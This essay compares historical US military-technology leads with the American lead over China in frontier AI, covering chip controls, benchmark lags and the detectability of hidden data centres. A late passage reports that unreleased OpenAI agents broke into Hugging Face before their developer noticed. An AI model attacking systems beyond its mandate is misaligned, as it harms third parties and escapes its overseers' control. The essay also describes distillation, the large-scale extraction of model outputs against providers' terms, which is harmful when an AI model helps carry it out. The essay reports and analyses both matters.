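A Soviet decision not to compete explains almost none of the American lead in atomic and hydrogen bombs. Stalin made the atomic bomb a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and he ordered a hydrogen bomb within a month of Truman ordering one.

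No public document gives the date of the Soviet decision to build quiet submarines. The submarines that entered service in 1968 were still loud, so quieting can't have been a high priority when they were designed. If the Victor III, which entered service in 1978, took six to ten years from the start of design to service, its design began between 1968 and 1972. The Akula took about eight years, from the start of design in 1976 to the end of 1984, when the first one joined the fleet.

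This was quick, but the Soviet Navy had wanted quieter submarines for years while the ministries that owned the shipyards resisted. The delay looks like difficulty from the Navy's side and choice from the ministries'. Priorities seem to have been the larger obstacle, since the yards did build quiet submarines once the government made it a national objective. Industrial capacity was also limited. Cote writes that a shortage of reactors apparently left the Charlie, a missile submarine of the same generation as the first Victors, with one reactor instead of two. Its top speed was only 24 knots, too slow to keep up with the American aircraft carriers it was meant to attack.

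EurAsian Times traces the J-20 to a late-1990s programme called J-XX and reports that the air force selected the Chengdu company's design in 2008. The late 1990s is the better starting date, because the air force was choosing among competing designs that engineers must have been working on for some time. Counting from 2008 would cut China's matching time to eight years.

If that date is right, China started while the F-22 was still in flight testing, so a late start can't explain any of the 11-year gap between the F-22 and the J-20. It could explain up to 15 of the 33 years between the F-117 and the J-20, but probably explains less. In the 1980s China was poor and mostly built fighters derived from Soviet designs of the 1950s, so it probably could not have built a stealth aircraft even if its leaders had made one a priority.

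The Su-57's matching time is the same as the J-20's if counted from 2002, when Russia chose Sukhoi to develop it. But the Soviet Union was already working on an advanced fighter in the 1980s. If the effort began with that programme, it lasted almost forty years and spanned the whole gap.

### What the Soviet Union and China bought instead

The Soviet Union spent heavily on air defence. In July 1961, American intelligence counted 56 missile sites around Moscow with 60 launching positions each, or 3,360 in all (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61*, 1961). Engineers had apparently designed that system to stop massed raids like those of the Second World War. Since late 1957 the Soviet Union had also put 350 to 400 sites into operation with a newer missile, the SA-2, to counter small numbers of aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

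Soviet leaders kept this priority for decades. In a declassified estimate from the late 1980s, the CIA reported that they were still investing about as much in strategic defences as in offensive forces. Their air defence force had more than half a million people and over 2,000 interceptor aircraft, about six for every bomber in the US Strategic Air Command.

Soviet planners relied mainly on ballistic missiles for attacking the United States, because American air defences could not stop them. Soviet bombers could also fire cruise missiles from a distance. The CIA estimated in 1984 that radar-absorbing materials could reduce the radar cross-section of existing Soviet bombers to about 1 square metre and that of cruise missiles to less than a hundredth of a square metre. By the fourth-root rule, a radar would detect such a missile at less than a third of the distance at which it would detect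 the bomber. Firing from a distance could therefore give an ordinary bomber some of the benefit of stealth.

The evidence that the Soviet Union chose not to compete is stronger for the B-2 than for the F-117. It had little use for a stealth bomber over North America, but a stealthy attack aircraft could have been valuable in a war in Western Europe, where NATO had many radars and missiles.

At sea, the Soviet Union put some of its best engineering into speed and depth instead of quietness. The Alfa, an attack submarine that appeared in 1970, had a titanium hull and a compact reactor cooled by liquid metal. It could dive to between 2,000 and 2,500 feet and travel at 45 knots. A torpedo must be about 50 per cent faster than an alerted submarine to be sure of catching it, which meant about 67 knots for an Alfa. American submarines at the time carried a torpedo that ran at about 25 knots.

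The Alfa shows that Soviet industry could build something very difficult, although the submarine was a poor investment. Cote reports that the Soviet Union deployed only six before cancelling the programme. The US Navy responded with better torpedoes, which were also more dangerous to ordinary Soviet submarines. Cote concludes that the Alfa probably helped American anti-submarine forces more than it helped the Soviet fleet.

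Longer-ranged missiles were a more successful alternative to quieting. From 1973 the Soviet Union deployed 42 Delta-class submarines, which could fire from far enough away that they no longer had to slip past American listening posts.

China made a similar choice about nuclear weapons. For decades after its first test in 1964, it kept a small arsenal, which its leaders considered enough to retaliate against an attack. American intelligence judged in 2001 that for about 20 years China had been technically able to put several warheads on one missile. The Pentagon first reported such a Chinese missile in service in 2015, 45 years after the first American one.

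The Pentagon's estimate of the Chinese arsenal then rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Such a rapid increase after decades of restraint suggests that policy had limited the number of warheads more than technology had. The increase is weaker evidence about the quality of Chinese warheads, because a country can build many more warheads without being able to match the best American designs.

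### What the Soviet collapse cut short

A third explanation for some of these gaps, besides technical failure and loss of interest, is that Russia's military programmes ran out of money after the Soviet Union ended in 1991.

By the late 1980s the Soviet Union seemed to be working on stealth. The CIA's *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988), quoted by The National Interest, judged that the Soviets "have begun a stealth development program". Two years earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted* reported a newsletter's claim that satellites had found a possible prototype. No public evidence has since confirmed that it was a stealth aircraft. MiG's advanced fighter, which had some features to reduce its radar cross-section, began taxi tests in 1994. It did not fly until 2000, largely for lack of money, and never entered production.

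The Soviet stealth effort was cut short before it succeeded, so it is unknown whether it would have succeeded later. The United States took nine years from the start of its stealth programme to the F-117's entry into service, and 19 years from the first F-22 design contracts to that aircraft's entry into service. A Soviet programme that began in 1982 would have put an aircraft into service in 1991 at the F-117's pace, or in 2001 at the F-22's pace.

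The second date is 19 years before the Su-57 entered service, so the collapse could account for about half of the 37-year gap. The Soviet Union's failure to field a stealth aircraft by 1991 is some evidence that building one was difficult. That evidence is weaker because we don't know how much money and talent the programme received.

The Soviet Union collapsed after its submarines had become nearly as quiet as American ones, and the collapse slowed further progress. Russia began building the Severodvinsk, the first of a new class of attack submarines, in 1993, but it took about twenty years to enter service.

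The Soviet collapse delayed Russia's stealth fighter but probably brought China's forward. Russia needed money and began selling China modern fighters in the early 1990s. Chinese engineers gained experience with better aircraft than their own industry could make, and early J-20s flew with Russian-derived engines.

### Soviet theorists and the military-technical revolution

Soviet engineers had access to the physics of stealth. *Antiradar Camouflage*, a Soviet book by Stepanov that American officials had translated, described ways to measure and reduce radar cross-section and included a section on the American test range at White Sands.

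Soviet military theorists also thought stealth could change how armies fought. In the 1970s they began to describe a *military-technical revolution*, in which computers, sensors and precise conventional weapons would overturn existing ideas about war. They expected armies to combine these in a "reconnaissance-strike complex", where sensors would find a target, computers would pass on its location, and a weapon would hit it before it could move. Westwick writes that they made stealth part of this scheme. A stealthy aircraft could carry the weapon through defences that would stop an ordinary one.

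Precision matters because the distance at which a blast destroys a given target grows only with the cube root of the yield:

$$r \propto Y^{1/3}$$

A weapon that lands ten times closer to the target needs only a thousandth of the yield. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the Soviet General Staff until 1984, argued publicly that new conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as nuclear ones. An American analyst quoted by Westwick went further and said stealth and precision had made nuclear weapons "both wasteful and irrelevant".

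The Pentagon held seminars on precise conventional weapons from 1973 to 1975, but Westwick thinks American analysts understood the implications more fully after they noticed the Soviet reaction. They began a second series of workshops in 1982. A later American study, *Discriminate Deterrence*, concluded that stealth and precision weapons could take over many missions once assigned to nuclear weapons. By the 1990s American strategists were calling the change a "revolution in military affairs". Policy changed more slowly, because by then the B-2 was well into production as a nuclear bomber and the commitment to nuclear deterrence was hard to reverse.

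If Soviet theorists considered stealth revolutionary, indifference can't explain why the Soviet Union had no stealth aircraft. They may have been too hard to build, since a reconnaissance-strike complex needed computers and microelectronics, and the Soviet Union was years behind in both. But the theorists didn't control the budget, and Ogarkov, who wanted more spending on advanced weapons, lost his post in 1984. Officers who want more funding also have a reason to call a foreign weapon revolutionary, just as the Pentagon had a reason to stress Soviet progress.

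A country can also take a weapon seriously without wanting to copy it. A Soviet text, held in translation by the CIA, presented stealth as an American attempt to get past the Warsaw Pact's air defences. If that was its purpose, better radars were an obvious response.

### Whether the two explanations are really separate

Critics can object that rivals choose not to compete *because* copying is hard. A finance minister who rejects a stealth bomber as too expensive is making a choice, but the bomber may be expensive only because the country lacks the right factories. In that case, evidence that a rival spent its money elsewhere doesn't count against the view that the lead lasted because copying was hard.

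The objection is partly right. A rival will prefer copying to an alternative, such as air defence, if

$$V_{\text{copy}} - C_{\text{copy}} > V_{\text{alternative}} - C_{\text{alternative}}$$

where $V$ is the value of each option to the rival and $C$ its cost. Difficulty raises $C_{\text{copy}}$, but the rival's enemies, geography and existing forces affect the other terms.

Suppose a stealth bomber is worth 100 to a rival and would cost 80 to copy, while better air defences are worth 60 and cost 20. The rival would gain 20 from the bomber and 40 from the defences, so it chooses the defences. If copying cost only 50, it would choose the bomber, so the difficulty of copying decided its choice. But if the bomber were worth only 50, because its enemy had few radars, the rival would choose the defences even if copying cost 30, and the difficulty of copying would not have affected its choice.

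A useful test is therefore whether a rival would have built the weapon if copying it had cost no more than the leader spent developing it. The Soviet Union probably would not have built a stealth bomber, since the United States had so little air defence to evade. It might well have built a stealthy attack aircraft for use in Europe, so difficulty may have contributed to its decision not to build one. China in the 1980s would probably have wanted better aircraft of almost every kind at American costs, so its late start partly reflects weak industry.

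Quieting was only a small part of the cost of a Soviet attack submarine, and the Soviet Union was paying for titanium hulls in the same period. But quieting competed with other programmes for resources. Admiral E. B. Hooper, who directed the US Navy's anti-submarine research, told Congress in 1964 that some improvements would require the Soviet Union to use "a lot of resources he has to pull away from something else".

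China-US Focus' *Why We Should Worry About China’s Relative Backwardness in Military Technology* (2017) cites political scientists who also treat the cost of copying as only one part of the decision. They expect a rising power to imitate the leader when inventing its own technology would cost more, when it knows little about how well the alternatives work, and when not imitating seems to carry more risk than a novel technology is worth. The Soviet Union had good information about at least one alternative, because its air defence missiles had shot down American aircraft in Vietnam. According to the article, all three conditions apply to China. If so, they would help explain why China has copied American stealth fighters much more persistently than the Soviet Union did.

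## Which of these conditions hold for AI

Different priorities partly explain the American leads in stealth and quiet submarines, but they can't explain a lead in AI, because China is plainly trying to match American AI. More than 1,100 large language models (AI systems trained mainly on text) compete in the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. An American lead will therefore last only if AI is hard to copy. Most of what made the older weapons hard to copy is weaker or missing for AI. The main exception is the supply of advanced chips.

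### Who pays for frontier AI

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the recurring revenue of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, above $65 billion a year. That is more than the United States spent on the whole B-2 programme, about $45 billion before adjusting for inflation. Anthropic reached this level even though the US government had declared it a supply chain risk, which effectively barred it from government work. A defence contractor in the same position would have lost most of its business.

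Governments also account for few users of large AI models. Pruet and colleagues estimate that one person in ten worldwide uses them, or roughly 800 million people. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that over a million people in the US Defense Department have used them. That is well under 1 per cent of the total, although one military contract may be worth thousands of ordinary subscriptions.

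Companies with many other customers can turn the military down. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after thousands of its employees signed a petition. Lockheed, by contrast, had no customer for the F-117 other than the military. Westwick points out, however, that AI grew out of military research dating back about fifty years. A government can therefore pay for a technology's early development and later become one of its smaller customers.

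*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) repeats Michael Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity rather than to a weapon, because AI makes many other tools possible. But some of those tools may have only government buyers. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) raised the possibility that military AI would be harder to build from commercial AI than many people expected, which would give the first countries to build it a larger advantage. For example, a program that identifies submarines from secret sonar recordings would have no civilian market, and a rival could not buy it.

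### How a customer can copy a model

A rival can learn from a commercial AI model by using it. In *distillation*, a company sends a more capable model a large number of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids some of the expensive trial and error behind those answers. For example, if a laboratory's model needed a thousand attempts at a hard programming problem in training before it could solve it reliably, a competitor could get the solution by paying for one answer.

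Scharre writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have caught foreign competitors extracting information from their models on a large scale, against their terms of service. He names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the Chinese companies that train on American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (late November 2026).

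American companies are making distillation harder. Some hide the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because a competitor's model can learn more from a worked solution than from a final answer. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such measures. Scharre wants Congress to let AI companies share information about distillation without breaking competition law, and he wants sanctions on the Chinese companies that distil American models. But a company can't fully prevent distillation while it sells answers to the public, because a distiller's questions can look much like any other customer's.

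The open sale of American computers helped the Soviet Union much less than access to an AI model helps a developer that distills it, or trains its own model on the outputs. Soviet industry had to manufacture the computers it copied. The developer is copying software, so it needs chips to train and run its model but no production line.

### Chips and the machines that print them

The closest equivalent in AI to the factories behind stealth aircraft is the industry that makes advanced chips. Chipmakers print circuits with *lithography*, which projects a pattern onto silicon with light. The smallest detail a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

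$$d \approx k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and $k$ depends on the process. With $k$ at 0.3, a deep-ultraviolet machine ($\lambda$ = 193 nanometres, $NA$ = 1.35) prints details of about 43 nanometres. An extreme-ultraviolet machine ($\lambda$ = 13.5, $NA$ = 0.33) prints details of about 12.

A factory without extreme-ultraviolet machines can print finer details by using several exposures for a layer, each slightly offset from the last. But each extra exposure can spoil the chip. If, for example, 95 per cent of chips survived each critical exposure, 60 per cent would survive ten exposures and 21 per cent would survive thirty. A country with older machines may therefore be able to make advanced chips, but not in large numbers.

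A Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines, not an American one, and the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to stop their sale to China. Scharre writes that China has kept making progress with older deep-ultraviolet machines that the restrictions don't cover, and he wants the United States to tighten controls together with the Netherlands and Japan. The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales showed the weakness of controls that depend on allies, because one allied company was enough to supply the Soviet Union with the milling machines it wanted.

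Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute, doubts that control of chips can protect a lead the way control of nuclear materials has. The physics of nuclear weapons has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have the weapons, partly because governments can deny others enriched uranium. AI chips are commercial goods sold worldwide in growing numbers, and he considers the American restrictions on them porous and politically short-lived.

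American policy since 2022 partly bears him out:

- In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.
- In December 2025 the White House agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Eighteen of the world's twenty largest groups of AI chips then relied mainly on chips of the same generation.
- By April 2026 no H200s had reached China under this policy, although the Commerce Department had issued some licences and Chinese customers had placed orders.
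- On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, through which Chinese companies use chips in other countries' data centres.

Renting chips had been an obvious way around a ban on buying them. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. If both reports are right, a shortage of chips can slow a Chinese laboratory within weeks. DeepSeek is trying to avoid this problem by moving to Huawei's Chinese-made Ascend chips, which requires rewriting software it built for Nvidia's.

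Chips therefore only partly meet the condition of a specialized industry. The machines that make them are at least as hard to copy as anything in a stealth factory, but the chips are for sale or rent, and a government can quickly reverse its controls on them.

### Training know-how

AI researchers publish much more than weapons designers ever could. Dotterrer lists three central methods that spread through open papers: the transformer (the basic design of current language models), chain-of-thought reasoning, and training on human ratings of a model's answers. New AI papers on the main open server for unreviewed research rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025.

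He also cites the March 2023 leak of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Within weeks, outsiders had made versions that followed instructions better or ran on smaller computers. In a leaked memo, a Google engineer concluded from such work that "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." These versions are weaker evidence than they look, because adapting a finished model is much easier than training a new one. More than three years later, the most capable models are still proprietary.

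Some of the skill in training a model is probably tacit. Engineers have to choose the mixture of data, keep thousands of chips working together and notice early when a run is going wrong. A published paper can describe the choices that worked without conveying how to make the next ones. The Modern War Institute article similarly argues that the skill of adapting a general model to a military task belongs to particular organizations and does not spread through papers.

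Know-how in AI also moves more easily between employers than know-how in stealth did, because an engineer can use most of it at any competing laboratory. Skill therefore spreads quickly among American companies, but China doesn't seem to have acquired most of its skill this way. In January 2025, DeepSeek came close to the best American systems with its R1 model. Nearly all of the roughly 200 people behind R1 had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China.

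The share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Researchers also moved between countries less over those years. China trains so many of its own experts that it doesn't have to wait for American ones to defect. The need for tacit knowledge should still slow countries with few experienced engineers, but China now has many.

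### Whether any AI data are irreplaceable

AI has no close equivalent to the record of nuclear tests. A country that wants new nuclear test data has to break a widely observed ban, but no agreement stops an AI laboratory from collecting text or running experiments. Laboratories can also use AI itself to produce training data. Pruet and colleagues describe an early system that learned Atari games by trial and error, without seeing a human play. The same approach works wherever a computer can check the result, as it often can in mathematics and programming, so a latecomer can generate much of the training data it needs.

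AI companies hold private records of how people use their models, and these records are probably useful for improving the models. But Chinese companies also have many users and can collect similar records.

Data from war are a better candidate. Scharre thinks the American campaign against Iran was probably the first significant use of large language models in battle. The United States used AI in that campaign to choose which targets to attack first and to plan strikes, sometimes while aircraft were already in flight. A country at peace can't easily gather records of how such a system performs in combat. It can run exercises, though, and it may gather combat records in its next war, whereas a country that has stopped nuclear testing gets no new data from test explosions.

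### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score. It reported in May 2026 that the best *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch counted an open model as caught up unless the earlier closed model was statistically better. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but most of the leading open models are Chinese.

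The true gap is probably larger. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and that American companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and make the gap look larger than it is.

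In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at computer hacking. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that the result covers only hacking and doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two American models made in April 2026. Later that summer, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another new Chinese model, was significantly below the latest frontier models.

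CAISI, the American government's counterpart to the British institute, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Reports from the autumn disagree about the trend. In October Bloomberg Intelligence said that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a public test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But the scores were 81.1 and 83.4, so the Chinese model lost 14 per cent more points than the American one. In November Tom's Hardware suggested that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the lag to nine months.

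DeepSeek got this close with much less computing. CAISI's estimate puts V4 Pro level with the best American models of August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and training V4 Pro took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$:

$$\frac{6.6 \times 10^{25}}{9.7 \times 10^{24}} \approx 6.8$$

Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given performance about threefold each year, according to the Modern War Institute article. Over eight months that would account for a factor of $3^{8/12}$, or about 2.1. DeepSeek must have gained the remaining factor of three elsewhere, perhaps from distillation or better engineering. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the factor of three may be partly an error.

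### Scharre's case for short leads

Scharre describes the present position as "essentially technological parity" and expects American leads in AI to be short. He argues that every armed force will soon have similar tools because AI comes from commercial companies. He thinks good policy could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. That would give the armed forces and cybersecurity experts time to prepare, but it would not be a lasting advantage. The American atomic monopoly lasted more than twice as long as 18 months.

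By most tests, Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones, so "parity" is too strong a word. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while American commentators have kept saying that China is catching up or might win.

Scharre is more convincing when he says that adoption matters more than invention. Suppose an American laboratory releases a model that the Pentagon takes 24 months to put into service. China has an equivalent eight months after the release and puts it into service in 12 months. The Chinese armed forces have the capability in month 20, four months before the Americans. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release. If they managed that, most of an eight-month lead would survive.

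Scharre also cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, which found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Scharre infers that skill in using weapons usually matters more than having the newest ones. But years are a poor unit for comparing tanks with AI, because a tank three years newer than its opponent may be only slightly better, while AI models can change a great deal in eight months.

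### An advantage in computing capacity

If two countries have equally good models, the one with more computing power may be able to use them more. With five times as many chips to spare, for example, it can analyse five times as many satellite images in a day. More computing power can also improve the answers, because current models solve harder problems when they reason for longer. Scharre accepts this point and wants the United States to restrict China's computing power even if China's models are as good as American ones.

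The largest American cloud companies spend about five times as much on AI as their Chinese counterparts. Capacity is also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though it warns that the two figures are hard to compare. In a shortage, a government whose companies own most of the chips could give its armed forces priority.

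China can partly compensate with electricity. It has more than twice the American generating capacity and is adding capacity about fifteen times as fast, so power is less likely to limit its data centres. In a war, ships, aircraft and forward bases may also lose contact with data centres and have to run smaller models on their own hardware. The American advantage in large data centres would be of little use there.

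Chinese models may also need less computing per task. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Price is a rough guide to computing, though, because Chinese companies are in a price war and the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. V4 Pro also didn't get as far in the attack.

Pruet and colleagues leave open whether computing capacity will decide national power. Computing capacity is still the best reason to expect an American advantage in AI to last, because a rival can copy a model's answers but not a data centre. How long the advantage lasts will depend on whether the chip controls hold.

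### AI that speeds up AI research

The other main objection to Scharre is that AI could do much of the work of improving AI, so whoever is ahead would move faster. Pruet and colleagues cite two essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which examine how rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive one.

Whether the lead would grow depends partly on how one measures it:

$$\text{capability gap} \approx \text{pace of progress} \times \text{lag}$$

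Epoch's average gap of 8 points and its stricter estimate of the lag, six months, imply a pace of about 16 points a year. If AI doubled that pace for everyone, and the follower got the benefit six months after the leader, the lag would still be six months but the gap would grow to 16 points. The follower's models would then be much worse than the leader's at any given moment. The lag would grow only if the follower could not speed up as much, for example because it had too few chips to run AI researchers. Distillation would help the follower, unless the leader kept its best models to itself.

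By mid-2026 there was little sign that the AI lead was feeding on itself. Epoch's estimate of the lag had grown from three months to four, and the lag in hacking had shrunk. The reports of a wider gap in November attribute it to chips and distillation defences rather than faster American research. These data can't rule out a lead that feeds on itself, because the effect might not show up in the figures until AI does most of the research.

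### The conditions compared

The table covers American leads in quality, so it leaves out the atomic monopoly. It counts know-how in submarine quieting as partial because the methods were not secret, but the shipyards had to learn strict quality control. Stealth and quieting have no closed record of data, since a rival can build its own radar range or record its own submarines.

| Condition | Stealth aircraft | Warhead design | Submarine quieting | Frontier AI |
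|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments are the only buyers | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Specialized industry | Present | Present | Present | Partial |
| Tacit knowledge | Present | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Data that rivals cannot gather later | Absent | Present since 1996 | Absent | Absent |
| Rivals had other priorities | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent |

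## Whether frontier AI could be developed in secret

A country could probably keep a new AI model's abilities secret for months, but it would struggle to hide the data centre that trained the model. The training methods would be safest before anyone announced that they worked. The trained model is a file, so a rival that stole it would have a working copy, while a rival that stole a bomber's drawings would still have to build the bomber.

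### Hiding a data centre

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The United States uses roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so its average demand is about 479 gigawatts:

$$\frac{4{,}200{,}000\ \text{GWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 479\ \text{GW} \qquad \frac{0.946}{479} \approx 0.2\%$$

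At full power, one site would therefore use about 0.2% of the country's electricity. That is too little to stand out in national statistics, but it is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the local utility would almost certainly notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) points out that satellites can easily see the power lines for such a site. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

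A smaller project could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Each year, new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, the same amount of computing would need about 32 megawatts three years later.

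The cooling equipment is harder to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that a 10-megawatt data centre could fit into 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. They cite a test in which a program examining satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

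The last column of the table gives estimates of how long each site would take to perform the $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations that Epoch attributes to training GPT-5. The estimates assume that each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| H100s | Power | What shows from above | Time to train GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large cooling plant | 19 days |
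| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 52 years |

The sites that satellites would miss are too slow to train a model of that size. The 10,000-chip site is the difficult case, because it is near the limit of detection and could finish training in six months. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed about threefold a year, a site of the same size that started a year later could match GPT-5 in about two months. But GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and a developer also needs chips for experiments. A hidden site of this size could therefore reproduce an older model much more easily than overtake the leading companies.

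Better methods also make counting chips less informative, because satellites can't detect a more efficient training method. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, an organization that tests AI models, who thinks that using computing more efficiently accounts for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Chip orders could also help reveal a secret project, because only three firms make the memory that advanced AI chips need, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which limits how large a hidden site could be. They could not rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go unnoticed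 if a government deliberately concealed it.

Scher and colleagues think even classified programmes will have bought chips through traceable channels. Tracing those purchases requires sales records, which an American agency could ask Nvidia for but a Chinese agency would probably have to steal.

A government could avoid most of these problems by using a data centre that everyone already knows about. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much they use it. Technology companies already ask landowners and officials to sign agreements to keep the companies' plans secret. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a farmer named Grosser who refused to sign one. Five months later, officials in his county said publicly that a developer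 was considering the county for a data centre.

Hiring could also reveal a project. If several hundred well-known researchers left for a government site, their colleagues would notice. Georgy Flyorov inferred that the atomic project existed because physics journals had stopped publishing research on fission. That clue would be weaker now, because AI companies already keep much of their best research to themselves. The government could also use a company's existing staff, so that nobody would have to move.

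### What companies already keep from the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but some of the companies' own publications support their account. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. It had checked many of the proofs by computer and warned that the others might contain errors.

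In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof he had worked on with an unreleased version of Claude. It was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported shortly afterwards that the claim was still unverified.

Outsiders learned of these abilities because the companies wanted to publicize them. A secret government project would have less reason to do so, but its models' actions could still expose it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. A secret project whose models did something similar could be exposed before its managers knew anything was wrong.

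Companies also announce some abilities but restrict who can use them. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was skilled at breaking into computer systems, according to PJ Media's *The Government Claims That Anthropic's 'Mythos' Is a 'Generational Leap'* (2026). OpenAI followed in September with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. A rival therefore knows roughly what these models can do but can't readily examine the restricted functions or distil them.

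Even the developer may not know everything its model can do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text, which AI companies normally treat as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where the company stands. The measure is

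$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of words or word fragments in the test and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. Lower scores are better.

GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's company code, where lower scores are better, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent. A later model scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent, and after an upgrade it began solving long-standing mathematical problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. A spy who learned a secret model's score could therefore tell whether it was better than earlier models, but would have to guess what it could do.

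### How quickly rivals reproduced reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Pruet and colleagues describe an immediate jump in performance on many difficult problems. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that the model did better when it had longer to think. The company did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

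| Date | Rival model | Time after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | Preview of DeepSeek's R1 | 10 weeks |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, with its weights and a paper on the method | 19 weeks |

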